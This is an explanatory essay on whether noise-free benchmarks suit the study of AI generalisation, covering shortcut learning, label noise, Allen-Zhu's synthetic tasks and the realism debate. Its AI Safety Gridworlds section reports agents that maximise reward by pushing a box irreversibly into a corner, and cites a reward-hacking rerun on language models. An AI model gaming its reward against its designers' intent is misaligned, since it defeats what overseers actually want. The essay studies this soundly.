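# Are noise-free benchmarks a sound first step in testing how AI generalises?

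## What a clean benchmark is, and what the question asks

A benchmark is a standard test for measuring and comparing AI systems. A clean benchmark is one whose makers fully control the inputs, rules and correct answers, and have removed random error and irrelevant variation. Typical examples are small puzzles, sets of artificial images and simulated worlds of a few dozen cells. Researchers often use such tests to study generalisation, a system's ability to handle cases it was not trained on, and leave messier conditions for later. Defenders of starting with clean tests argue that they isolate the core of the problem, while critics argue that they leave out much of what determines whether a system succeeds in use.

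### The cow and the pasture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a category to a photograph. Its developers collect photographs, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and split the collection at random. They train the program on one part, the training set, and hold back the other, the test set, to measure accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test photographs that the program labels correctly. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows a cow, and nearly every cow in the collection stands in a pasture. A classifier that responds to grass and ignores the animal will score very well, because the random split put the same mix of scenes into both parts.

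Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated the problem with three photographs given to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. Three photographs prove little, so the researchers also measured the effect on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images from camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% of images from new sites. The new sites had different backgrounds and lighting, but were in the same region and had the same range of species.

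The animal is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the right answer. "Grass means cow" is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the data at hand by relying on a property that stops predicting the answer when conditions change. A test on more pasture photographs is in-distribution, meaning its data resemble the training data. A test on beach photographs is out-of-distribution, because its data differ systematically from the training data.

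In-distribution tests alone cannot show whether a model has learned the intended rule or a shortcut, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once the shapes moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. It learned this shortcut even though the drawings had no blur, clutter or wrong labels.

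### Five things called noise

Noise is variation that carries no information about the right answer. By that definition, the pasture in the collection described above is not noise, because it predicts cows extremely well. It is a nuisance feature, since grass is irrelevant to what makes an animal a cow. Discarding every blurred photograph and correcting every label would not remove this shortcut.

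The word "noise" covers at least five different things:

- Wrong labels, also called label noise, are recorded answers that are false, whether in the training data or in the test's answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found such errors to be pervasive in popular tests of language models.
- Degraded inputs are hard to read. In the wildlife pictures, animals blur with motion, disappear into the dark or stand behind bushes.
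- Irrelevant content surrounds a perfectly legible task. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, wrapped office requests in organisational background that an AI agent could ignore without loss.
- Random dynamics make the same action lead to different results on different occasions, as when a robot's wheels sometimes slip.
- Unclear success criteria leave open what the right answer is. An image set called HappyFaces, which its makers describe in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, includes smiling faces with the word "SAD" written across them, and the training examples do not settle whether the face or the word counts.

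These kinds of noise behave differently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes label errors caused by degraded images. Two popular methods for learning from faulty labels failed on these errors in ways they did not when fallible annotators made errors at a comparable rate. An error rate alone, such as "10% of the labels are wrong", is therefore an incomplete description of the noise.

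Where the noise enters also matters. Yu and colleagues varied the noise in an agent's learning experience separately from the noise in its final test. On a clean test, agents that had learned under noise improved only 25.5% to 42.1% as much as agents that had learned without it, depending on the kind of noise. A clean test can therefore measure how much noise harmed an agent's earlier learning.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a formal version of the split between task and noise. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) divides an environment into two parts. The first contains what matters to the task, which is the starting state, how states follow from actions, and the reward. The second contains noise, which has its own starting point and way of changing. An out-of-distribution test keeps the first part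 and replaces the second, for instance by playing a different video in the background. In these terms, a clean benchmark removes the second part. To do that, its maker must first know which part is which, and a photograph of a cow isn't already divided that way.

### A clean benchmark in detail: AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small worlds for testing whether reinforcement-learning agents behave safely. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and each cell is empty or holds a wall or another object. The agent moves left, right, up or down. It loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal cell. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

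Each world keeps two scores. The reward, written R, is the number that the agent receives and learns to maximise. The performance function, written R\*, measures what the designers actually want, and the agent never receives it. In one world a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, or take a longer route and push it sideways, which it could later undo. The designers subtract ten points from R\* for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the resulting totals:

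| Route | R (the agent receives it) | R\* (hidden from the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximises R gains two points by moving the box irreversibly. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both ignored whether the box could be moved back.

The designers call this a specification problem because R and R\* differ. In their robustness problems, the two scores are the same and the agent faces some other difficulty. One of these problems is a small out-of-distribution test, in which agents train in a world with a bridge across a lake of lava and the designers then shift the bridge by one cell. After a million training steps, Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted version, sometimes running straight into the lava.

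Some of the gridworlds include chance. In one, a tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and in another, each watered tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The designers chose these odds, so the randomness is a known and controlled part of the rules. The larger simplification is that the gridworlds define success with an explicit formula, R\*. In real applications, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, R\* exists only implicitly, in what the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer can look it up.

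### Internal and ecological validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a test result can be attributed to the cause the tester claims. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, list several things that reduce it, including annotation errors and too little variation in the test items. They also found that simple statistical models that only counted words and word pairs could predict the answers to several language-model benchmarks, so a high score on such a benchmark need not come from reasoning.

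Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. The camera pictures have more ecological validity than the gridworlds because biologists sort through such pictures. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* points out that the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term with a different meaning, so older texts may not use it in this sense.

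A clean benchmark does not automatically have internal validity. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the gridworlds on language models and found a counterexample. In the world with the freezing tile, a safe agent accepts the risk of interruption and does not press a button that would disable the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, close to the best possible. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile, marked "I", for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose, so the score, though correct, was not evidence of safe behaviour.

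The same rerun reintroduced some noise, because Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models the goal of each world, so the success criterion was unclear. When they told a sister model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its task in a boat-race world was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that missing instructions were not the main problem, because the Thinking model reached 48.42 without any. But the Instruct model's 31-point gain is large, and the comparison with a more capable model does not account for it.

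### What "a sound first step" can mean

Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, called creating simple test worlds "a necessary step" towards safer agents. A clean benchmark can serve four purposes, and each implies a different prediction about what happens outside the test.

Researchers can use a clean benchmark as a screen, rejecting systems that fail it. The reasoning, given in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, is that an algorithm that misbehaves in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Systems that fail the clean test but succeed in noisy conditions would refute this, and such systems are conceivable. For example, in the lava world, one of Çağatan and Zhao's models stepped into the lava after misjudging its position on a grid made of text characters, a mistake that a system with a camera might never make.

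Diagnosis means finding out why a system fails. If a classifier recognises a cow on grass and misses the same cow pasted onto sand, the background is the cause. The diagnosis would be refuted if engineers removed that cause and the system still failed just as often in noisy conditions. *TRACTA* (2026) claims roughly this diagnostic use for its synthetic test of reasoning about movements over time, which it presents as a controlled benchmark for studying methods and expressly not as validation for operational use. The paper also notes that one known shortcut was removed, and that this does not prove there are no others.

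For rankings, the relevant quantity is concurrence, the degree to which two benchmarks put systems in the same order. If every system's score drops by half in the field, the clean benchmark's ranking still holds. It fails if the system that wins the clean test regularly loses under noise. Evidence about scores is easily mistaken for evidence about order. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, reports moderate agreement between simulated and real responses for one robot-control model across four tasks (an adjusted R² of 0.614, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but notes that this is not evidence about how models rank.

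The most ambitious use of a clean benchmark is to guarantee that a system is fit to deploy. A single system that passes and then fails in use refutes that guarantee. The gridworld designers made no such claim, and wrote that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

Much of the disagreement over clean benchmarks comes from treating evidence about one use of them as evidence about another. If a system passes a clean benchmark and then fails in a hospital, this shows that passing does not guarantee success in practice, but it is not evidence against using the benchmark to screen out systems that fail it.

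### Three arguments in dispute

One argument is over whether benchmarks should isolate causes or resemble the real world. Leike and colleagues chose simple worlds partly to limit confounding factors, the unintended influences that make it hard to tell what caused a result. A year later Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, called the field's existing test worlds "poor substitutes for learning with real-world data" and blamed them for brittle agents. They added natural complexity but kept training and test data strictly separate, so a benchmark can become more realistic without giving up all control.

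Defenders of clean tests also claim that real data adds clutter but little structure that matters for generalisation. The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* accepts toy problems as a useful starting point but disputes this claim, citing an experiment led by Felix Hill. In that experiment, agents that learned language in an interactive three-dimensional world generalised better than agents that learned the same language from still images. A reader's reply beneath the essay points out that people in simple laboratory experiments bring a lifetime of rich experience, so a simple test can still reveal what that experience taught them. Hill's result concerns clean training, so it does not show that a clean test of a richly trained system is misleading.

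The remaining argument is that noise hides shortcuts, which can be read in two ways that support opposite conclusions. The first reading, which favours clean benchmarks, is that noise in a test hides the shortcut from the tester. Imagine 100 test photographs of cows, 95 in pastures and five on beaches, and a classifier that misses the five on beaches. A tester who knows the answer key is perfect has to explain the misses, and can see that all five cows are on beaches. To a tester who expects a few faulty labels, the same misses look like labelling errors. Vendrow and colleagues found something similar, with label errors obscuring real failures of language models on simple tasks.

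On the second reading, a clean test omits the conditions under which a shortcut fails. If the testers keep only photographs of well-lit cows in pastures, the classifier scores 100%. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) gives a mathematical version in which the training data, and therefore the learned shortcut, stay fixed, but the outcome on new data depends on which family of test cases the tester picks. This reading counts only against clean benchmarks that hold the background constant. A test can have a perfect answer key and no blurred photographs and still include a cow on a beach, if its makers think to include one.

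## The case for isolating one cause and the case for realism

The case for clean benchmarks relies on a method much older than AI, which is to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed, as in the test that moves the same cow from grass to sand. The experimenter can then attribute any difference in the results to the cause that changed.

### Idealisation in physics and psychology

The philosopher Ernan McMullin called this method "Galilean idealisation" in a 1985 paper of that name. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall, but air resistance and friction affect every real fall. He rolled smooth balls down smooth slopes to reduce these influences, and reasoned about what would happen without them. McMullin stressed that scientists can later undo a good idealisation. They add friction back, calculate how much it changes the result, and gain confidence in the original law if the calculation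 matches what they observe.

The psychologist Douglas Mook made the bolder claim in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that some experiments do not need external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. He argued that these experiments test a theory's prediction rather than estimate what usually happens in the world. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. A leading theory held that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, but monkeys given a choice between a wire figure that gave milk and a cloth-covered figure that gave none preferred the cloth one. This contradicted the theory, even though wild monkeys never face such a choice.

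The small network that told stars from moons by their position is an experiment of this kind. It has no practical use, but it shows that a system can have high in-distribution accuracy without having learned the intended rule. Mook acknowledged that his defence covers only experiments that test a theory. Anyone who uses a laboratory result to predict performance elsewhere still has to show that the result holds there.

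### Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks

The fullest recent use of the method in AI is a comparison of architectures, the ways of arranging the computations inside a language model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, replaced this text with artificial data and compared the approach to a physicist's use of frictionless planes and vacuum chambers.

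Allen-Zhu found three difficulties with comparing architectures on real text:

- The usual yardstick, the model's average error in predicting the next token, mixes many skills together. A design that memorises quickly can score well on it while reasoning poorly.
- Chance differences between training runs can exceed the differences between designs, and at the scale that universities can afford, models fail even simple reasoning questions.
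- Real text contains few examples of hard reasoning and few of intermediate difficulty, so whether a model picks up a skill can depend on luck.

A random seed determines the parts of a training run left to chance, such as the network's starting values. For models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 100 billion tokens of text, Allen-Zhu reported that accuracy varied by 2% to 4% or more between seeds, while the difference between architectures was 1% to 2%. On one retrieval test, scores varied by 9% between seeds. This noise comes from the training run itself, so it would remain even if every sentence in the text were true and well written.

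His alternative was to train small models from scratch on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill.

| Task | What the model must do | Intended skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps | Reasoning depth |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | Reasoning breadth |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies | Knowledge capacity |
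| Mano | Evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 | Knowledge manipulation |
| Lano | Produce sequences that obey a formal grammar | Hierarchical structure |

In Depo, the model sees a shuffled list of pairs, and each pair means that the second item follows the first. Take the list D→B, A→C, B→A, C→D. One step from A leads to C, two lead to D, and three lead to B, so asking which item is three steps after A is a three-hop question. The model has to answer without writing out the steps, because doing so would turn a three-hop question into three one-hop questions. Allen-Zhu's lists had up to 375 pairs and eight hops in one version, and up to 125 pairs with longer names and 16 hops in another. The items mean nothing, so the model can't use knowledge of the world to guess.

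These tasks led Allen-Zhu to add what he called Canon layers to the Transformer, the standard architecture. A Transformer moves information between tokens through attention, which searches all the preceding text. A Canon layer mixes each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. On the eight-hop version of Depo, an ordinary Transformer scored close to zero on four-hop questions, while the same Transformer with Canon layers scored above 50% on eight-hop questions. Both models saw the same data in the same order, so the added layers are the natural explanation for the difference.

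The method also corrected an existing explanation of Mamba2's performance. Mamba2 is a rival architecture that compresses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. It includes a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens, much as a Canon layer does. When Allen-Zhu removed that component, Mamba2 fell to the level of gated linear attention, a much simpler design. The mixing component contributed more to Mamba2's performance than the elaborate memory it is known for, which a comparison of the two complete designs could not have revealed.

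Clean data did not remove chance variation between training runs. The smallest Transformer answered 43% of four-hop questions correctly on lists of 225 pairs, but 100% in a separate run with lists of 300 pairs, which ought to be harder. Synthetic tasks have the advantage of often producing differences between designs as large as 90% against 5%, which are clear despite this variation. Allen-Zhu also compared designs across three levels of data difficulty and four model sizes, so that no conclusion depended on one pair of runs.

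### The check against real text

Allen-Zhu then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text to see whether the findings held. Some did. Gated linear attention improved markedly with Canon layers, and Mamba2 got worse without its mixing component. But Canon layers made no clear difference to the standard Transformer, and the models were too weak to test the predictions about reasoning depth. One task gave the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. Models scored 30% to 36% when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

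In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) ran a much larger check, training 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. This time the benefit of Canon layers to Transformers was visible. At every size, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on average across 13 standard tests. The improvement at the best settings was 0.8 to 1.5 points.

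The direction of the effect therefore carried over, but nobody could have predicted its size from the synthetic tasks, where Canon layers had multiplied reasoning depth by two to four. The Transformers with Canon layers also used a different scheme for encoding word positions, so the comparison changed more than one thing. Part 4.1 had concluded that adding Canon layers to Mamba2 and similar designs never hurts, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2 scored 43.1 with them and 45.4 without them. Allen-Zhu accepts that this was a real regression.

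Transformers also learned multi-hop reasoning faster than competing architectures on the synthetic tasks. Real pretraining did not clearly confirm this, because almost every model scored no better than guessing on the birth-year question. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. Allen-Zhu concludes that real pretraining is too insensitive to reveal the difference, and that synthetic tasks distinguish architectures better.

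He may be right, since the benefit of Canon layers to Transformers also appeared only at the larger scale. But this reasoning needs a limit, because if agreement with real training counts in favour of the clean task and disagreement shows only that real training is a poor test, no result could count against the clean task.

Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, propose a rule that sets such a limit. Their "data probes" are artificial sequences from a random process whose probabilities the researcher knows exactly. For each claim h, researchers state in advance what would refute it, and then apply the condition

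Accept(h) = 1 if and only if IV(h) = 1 and EV(h) = 1.

A claim h has internal validity, written IV(h) = 1, if the predicted effect appears in the artificial data. It has external validity, written EV(h) = 1, if an effect in the same direction appears in a matched real setting and the claim survives the tests that could have refuted it there. A result with only internal validity is "probe-local", and researchers should not claim that it transfers. By this standard, the benefit of Canon layers to Transformers transfers, but the difference in multi-hop reasoning is local to the synthetic tasks. That difference might still be real, but nobody has yet shown that it matters for models that learn from ordinary text.

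The external half of the rule is harder to satisfy, as Wang and colleagues' worked example illustrates. They trained a small model on sequences in which fixed probabilities governed each next symbol. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the output went from too predictable to typical to erratic, as they had expected. They checked for the same trend in a comparable model trained on real text, but only qualitatively.

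Computer scientist Aditi Raghunathan defended "spherical cows" at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The phrase comes from a joke about a physicist who simplifies a dairy problem by assuming the cow is a sphere. In the talk's abstract, ICML's *Beyond benchmarks*, she argues that real-world benchmarks cannot easily capture qualities such as creativity and adaptability, and that minimal examples can expose blind spots in current methods.

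One of her examples meets the two-part rule well. Stylised models suggested that pretraining on more text could make a model worse after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular use. Her group then tested this on real data, and a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. For creativity, the abstract's evidence is a set of minimal examples in which models that predict one token at a time produced less diverse and original output than alternatives. Drawing a conclusion about creativity from these examples depends on whether they capture what people mean by the word, and controlling the data cannot establish that.

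### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik raised the more basic objection that varying one factor at a time breaks up the combinations in which factors naturally occur. Psychologists already sampled people to draw conclusions about a population, and Brunswik argued that they should sample situations in the same way. He called this representative design. In one study, an experimenter interrupted a student at intervals during her ordinary day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at.

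Brunswik's point applies to benchmark scores. If testers draw 1,000 photographs at random from those a system will face, an accuracy of 80% suggests that the system will be right about 80% of the time in use. If they invent the test items instead, the score only measures accuracy on those items, though the items may still be excellent for finding out why the system fails.

Ulric Neisser made a similar criticism of memory research in 1978. He complained that decades of laboratory work had revealed little about the questions that interest people outside the laboratory, such as how they remember their own lives. Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder replied in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989) that a natural setting does not make a finding general. If they had to choose, they preferred an artificial method with widely applicable results to a natural method without them. They argued that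 everyday settings have too many uncontrolled influences for a researcher to tell what caused what.

Their distinction weakens any argument that a benchmark must be good because it looks realistic. But it does not show that the results of a particular clean benchmark generalise. That has to be tested for each benchmark, as the mixed record of the Canon layers illustrates.

Harm de Vries, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Christopher Manning brought the realist case to AI in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), which concerns systems that people operate by speaking or typing. They listed common ways benchmarks depart from real use. Some contain synthetic language or tasks that nobody needs done. Others use sentences from paid workers who would never use the product, or who saw a script that shaped their wording. Many test single commands, although real users correct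 themselves and ask follow-up questions. Users' untidy phrasing is part of the problem an interface has to solve, so removing it changes the task. A benchmark of neat commands can still isolate one component, but it cannot show that people will be able to use the system.

AI researchers also have a practical reason to study systems close to full scale. Some failures, and some remedies, may depend on details of large models' behaviour that small models don't share. Researchers who study only toy settings might therefore miss a failure, or develop a remedy that doesn't work at full scale. However, a success at full scale has many possible explanations, so it is weaker evidence for the idea behind the method.

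Appeals to "ecological validity" rarely settle these disputes because the term is too vague. Gijs Holleman and colleagues made this criticism in *The "Real-World Approach" and Its Problems* (2020) and urged researchers to specify the situation and behaviour they want to understand. The term has also changed meaning, which adds to the confusion. Brunswik used it for how well a cue indicates some property of the environment. In a photo collection where nearly every cow stands in a pasture, grass has high ecological validity in his sense, even though it is a shortcut. In the modern sense, the same collection has more ecological validity for a farmer than for somebody who sorts holiday pictures.

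### Davis's criticism and how far Part 4.1 answers it

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a detailed realist case against Part 2.1 of Allen-Zhu's series, which Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu released the year before Part 4.1. Ye and colleagues generated artificial school mathematics problems, trained a small Transformer on them from scratch, and drew conclusions about how language models reason.

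Davis objected that the problems don't resemble real ones. A typical sentence reads "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13", and the final question asks how many "Backpack" a school has. Real word problems require common sense, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk ends up with less milk and more money. Ye and colleagues left such knowledge out on purpose.

Davis also rejected their description of the data as highly diverse. They had counted at least 7 billion solution patterns for problems with 15 operations, but he pointed out that a few choices at each of 15 steps can produce that total, and that all the sentences follow one narrow template. He was also unimpressed by the model's success on problems with 21 operations after training on at most 15, since the new problems differed only in length.

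Davis's most memorable criticism was of the arithmetic. Calculations modulo 23 start again from zero at 23, as a clock starts again at 12, so 17 + 13 = 7. Davis observed that seven children with 20 cookies each would then have two cookies between them. The usual rules about "more" and "less" also no longer hold. Ye and colleagues chose this arithmetic to avoid errors with large numbers, but Davis replied that they could have assigned each quantity a small, plausible value first and then written problems to fit.

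Davis anticipated the defence that the study was a deliberate idealisation, and asked why, in that case, the paper presented it as a study of word problems. He would not have written his critique if the paper had claimed only to analyse how a Transformer handles arithmetic constraints modulo 23. He accepted one of its findings, that the model learned to produce the shortest solutions, as sound and rather interesting. He also granted that if this small system can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too, which is the kind of conclusion Mook defended. He disputed several other findings in detail, but much of his case concerns the difference between what the experiment tested and what the paper claimed.

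Part 4.1 chose its tasks by four criteria. The tasks should require many layers of processing, test reasoning without written steps, avoid rewarding models merely for handling inputs longer than those they trained on, and concern skills that matter in practice. These criteria and the tasks themselves answer some of Davis's objections.

Mano comes close to what Davis asked for. It has no schools or backpacks, only expressions such as (7 × 20) + (5 − 3), with the operators written first, which equals 4 modulo 23. The strange arithmetic now has a clear purpose, because the tables of results for the numbers 0 to 22 give the model a small set of facts to memorise and then combine. Davis had dismissed the earlier paper's success on longer problems, and Part 4.1 sets aside that kind of generalisation because it is unstable between training runs.

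Davis's other objections still hold. The fourth criterion is relevance to practice, but Allen-Zhu relies on judgement to apply it and offers no way to measure it. None of the criteria requires common sense or varied language, which Davis considers the most interesting part of word problems. Five tasks cover more skills than one, but the examples within most of them are very uniform. Some labels also overstate what the tasks contain. Allen-Zhu's example of "knowledge manipulation" is determining whether a named person was born in an even or odd month, but a high score on Mano does not show that a model could do this.

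Davis also argued that a Transformer trained only on such problems is not a language model, because the training data shape its abilities as much as the architecture does. This objection applies to any choice of synthetic tasks, but not to the findings that the later training runs on real text confirmed.

### The same dispute in vision science

Vision scientists had a similar dispute in 2005, when *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing commentaries. Physiologists had long studied the visual system by recording nerve cells while an animal looked at simple patterns, such as bars and evenly spaced stripes. The question was whether to replace these patterns with photographs and films of natural scenes.

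In *In Praise of Artifice*, Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended the use of simple patterns, such as stripes, to study vision. A natural scene contains many features that tend to occur together, so when a cell responds, it is hard to tell which feature caused the response. With stripes, the experimenter can change the angle and nothing else. Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan answered in *A Natural Approach to Studying Vision* that cells often respond to a combination of features in ways that their responses to the separate features do not predict, so natural scenes can reveal behaviour that simple patterns miss. Both sides wanted a theory of how the visual system handles natural scenes, but they disagreed about which images would help researchers develop one.

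Felsen and Dan's objection matters for AI because neural networks can also respond unexpectedly to combinations of changes. Suppose an animal classifier loses five percentage points of accuracy when photographs are blurred, and five when the background changes. If the effects add up, it will lose ten points when both happen. But blur might hide the animal's outline and make the classifier rely more on the background, and it could then lose 30. Separate clean tests of blur and background would measure each effect correctly but miss the larger loss.

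An experimenter can respond by testing the combination under controlled conditions, which keeps Rust and Movshon's advantage. This works for a few factors, but ten factors that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and the experimenter has to know what the ten factors are. Natural data include common combinations without anyone having to list them, but they make the causes hard to separate.

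### From diagnosis to ranking and guarantees

The argument for isolation justifies using clean benchmarks to diagnose why a model performs as it does, provided researchers limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested. For example, Allen-Zhu could show that a small mixing component accounted for much of Mamba2's performance on his tasks without showing that those tasks resemble ordinary language.

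Anyone who ranks systems by a clean test also has to assume that whatever the testers removed would not change the order. If system A scores 90% on a clean test and system B scores 80%, but blurring the inputs takes 40 points from A and 10 from B, then B leads by 70% to 50% on the blurred inputs. More careful control of the clean test could not have revealed this, because the testers had removed the blur that causes the reversal. Physicists can often calculate how friction will affect a rolling ball, but nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how an arbitrary mixture of noise will affect a neural network. Testers therefore have to measure whether a ranking holds under noise.

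A guarantee covers all the conditions in which people will use a system, including those the benchmark's makers did not foresee. Isolating one cause cannot support a guarantee, because it leaves conditions out. Realism alone cannot support one either. A random sample of this year's scans from one hospital can show how often a system errs on similar scans, but not how often it will err if the hospital buys a new scanner next year.

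## What noise does to learning and to measurement: the mathematics

Wrong labels are the kind of noise whose effects are easiest to calculate. Wrong labels in a test's answer key distort a finished model's score, while those in the training data change what the model learns, and correcting the answer key does not undo that change.

### How a faulty answer key distorts a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers, cow and camel, and a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the recorded answers are wrong. A model's true accuracy, a, is the share of items on which its answer is actually right. The model earns credit when it and the answer key are both right. It also earns credit when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must then agree. If the wrong labels fall at random, both are right on a share (1 − η)a of the items, and both are wrong on a share η(1 − a). The expected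 score is the sum:

score = (1 − η)a + η(1 − a) = η + (1 − 2η)a

When η = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. The noise reduces the difference between them from ten points to five. In general, it multiplies every difference in accuracy between models by 1 − 2η.

Smaller differences take more test items to detect, because scores vary by chance with the choice of items. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the noise multiplies it by at least 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 4 when η = 0.25. The multiplier is larger than this minimum because faulty labels also make the scores vary more. In this example it is about 4.3 if both models answer the same items. It is nearly 18 if each model gets its own random sample, because a perfect model's score varies on a noisy test but not on a clean one.

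As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, 1 − 2η is positive and the better model still has the higher expected score. Random label errors therefore make a ranking harder to establish without reversing it. But the errors may not be random. If 4% of the items show cows on beaches, and the background misled the annotators into labelling them all as camels, a model that relies on the background will score 100% and a perfect model 96%.

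### Why one score cannot reveal a shortcut

A model whose shortcut fails on 4% of test items has a true accuracy of 96%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the model scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 91.4%. A perfect model on a test with 8.6% wrong labels also scores 91.4%. A tester who sees only this score cannot tell whether the model has a shortcut or the answer key has more errors than expected.

| | Shortcut model, 5% of labels wrong | Perfect model, 8.6% of labels wrong |
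|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Score where the shortcut works | 95% | 91.4% |
| Score where the shortcut fails | 5% | 91.4% |
| Score with correct labels | 96% | 100% |

On 1,000 items, the shortcut model appears to make 86 mistakes. Of these, 38 are real and 48 are correct answers marked wrong because of faulty labels. Two more real mistakes earn credit because the key is wrong too. With a clean key, the tester would see only the 40 real mistakes.

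A tester who knows the noise rate can tell the two models apart by rearranging the formula to a = (score − η)/(1 − 2η), which gives (0.914 − 0.05)/0.9 = 96% for the shortcut model and 100% for the perfect one. Experts can estimate η by rechecking a random sample of the labels, but any error in that estimate changes the calculated accuracy. If the tester thought η was 4%, the shortcut model's accuracy would come out as 95%.

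The corrected accuracy shows that the model fails on some items, but not what those items have in common. To find that out, the tester needs separate scores for each group, such as animals on their usual backgrounds and animals on unusual ones. With 40 unusual items, the shortcut model would match the key on about two and the perfect model on about 37, so even a small group is enough to tell them apart without knowing the noise rate. But someone must have recorded the backgrounds and suspected that they matter.

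### When noise makes the shortcut the better rule

Wrong labels in the training data can give a model good reason to learn the shortcut. The standard example is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their recipe for two training sets and a test set has three steps:

1. Put each digit from 0 to 4 in one class and each digit from 5 to 9 in the other.
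2. Switch the class of a random 25% of the images. The result is the recorded label.
3. Colour each image red or green according to its recorded label, but use the opposite colour for 20% of one training set, 10% of the other and 90% of the test set.

The digit's shape is the core feature, and a model that identifies it without error matches 75% of the recorded labels in every set. Colour, the shortcut, matches 80% and 90% of the labels in the two training sets, or about 85% overall, but only 10% in the test set.

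| Rule or training method | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone, read perfectly | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error across all the training data, which here favours relying on colour. Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is instead designed to find features for which the same prediction rule is best in both training sets. Colour does not qualify because it is more reliable in one set than in the other.

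The amount of label noise determines whether shape or colour predicts the training labels better. Without noise, shape would be right 100% of the time and colour still only 85%, so shape would be the better rule whenever fewer than 15% of the labels were wrong. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and includes a version in which shape is the better rule. In that version, 10% of labels are flipped and colour is mismatched in 20% and 25% of cases, so shape matches 90% of the training labels and colour about 78%.

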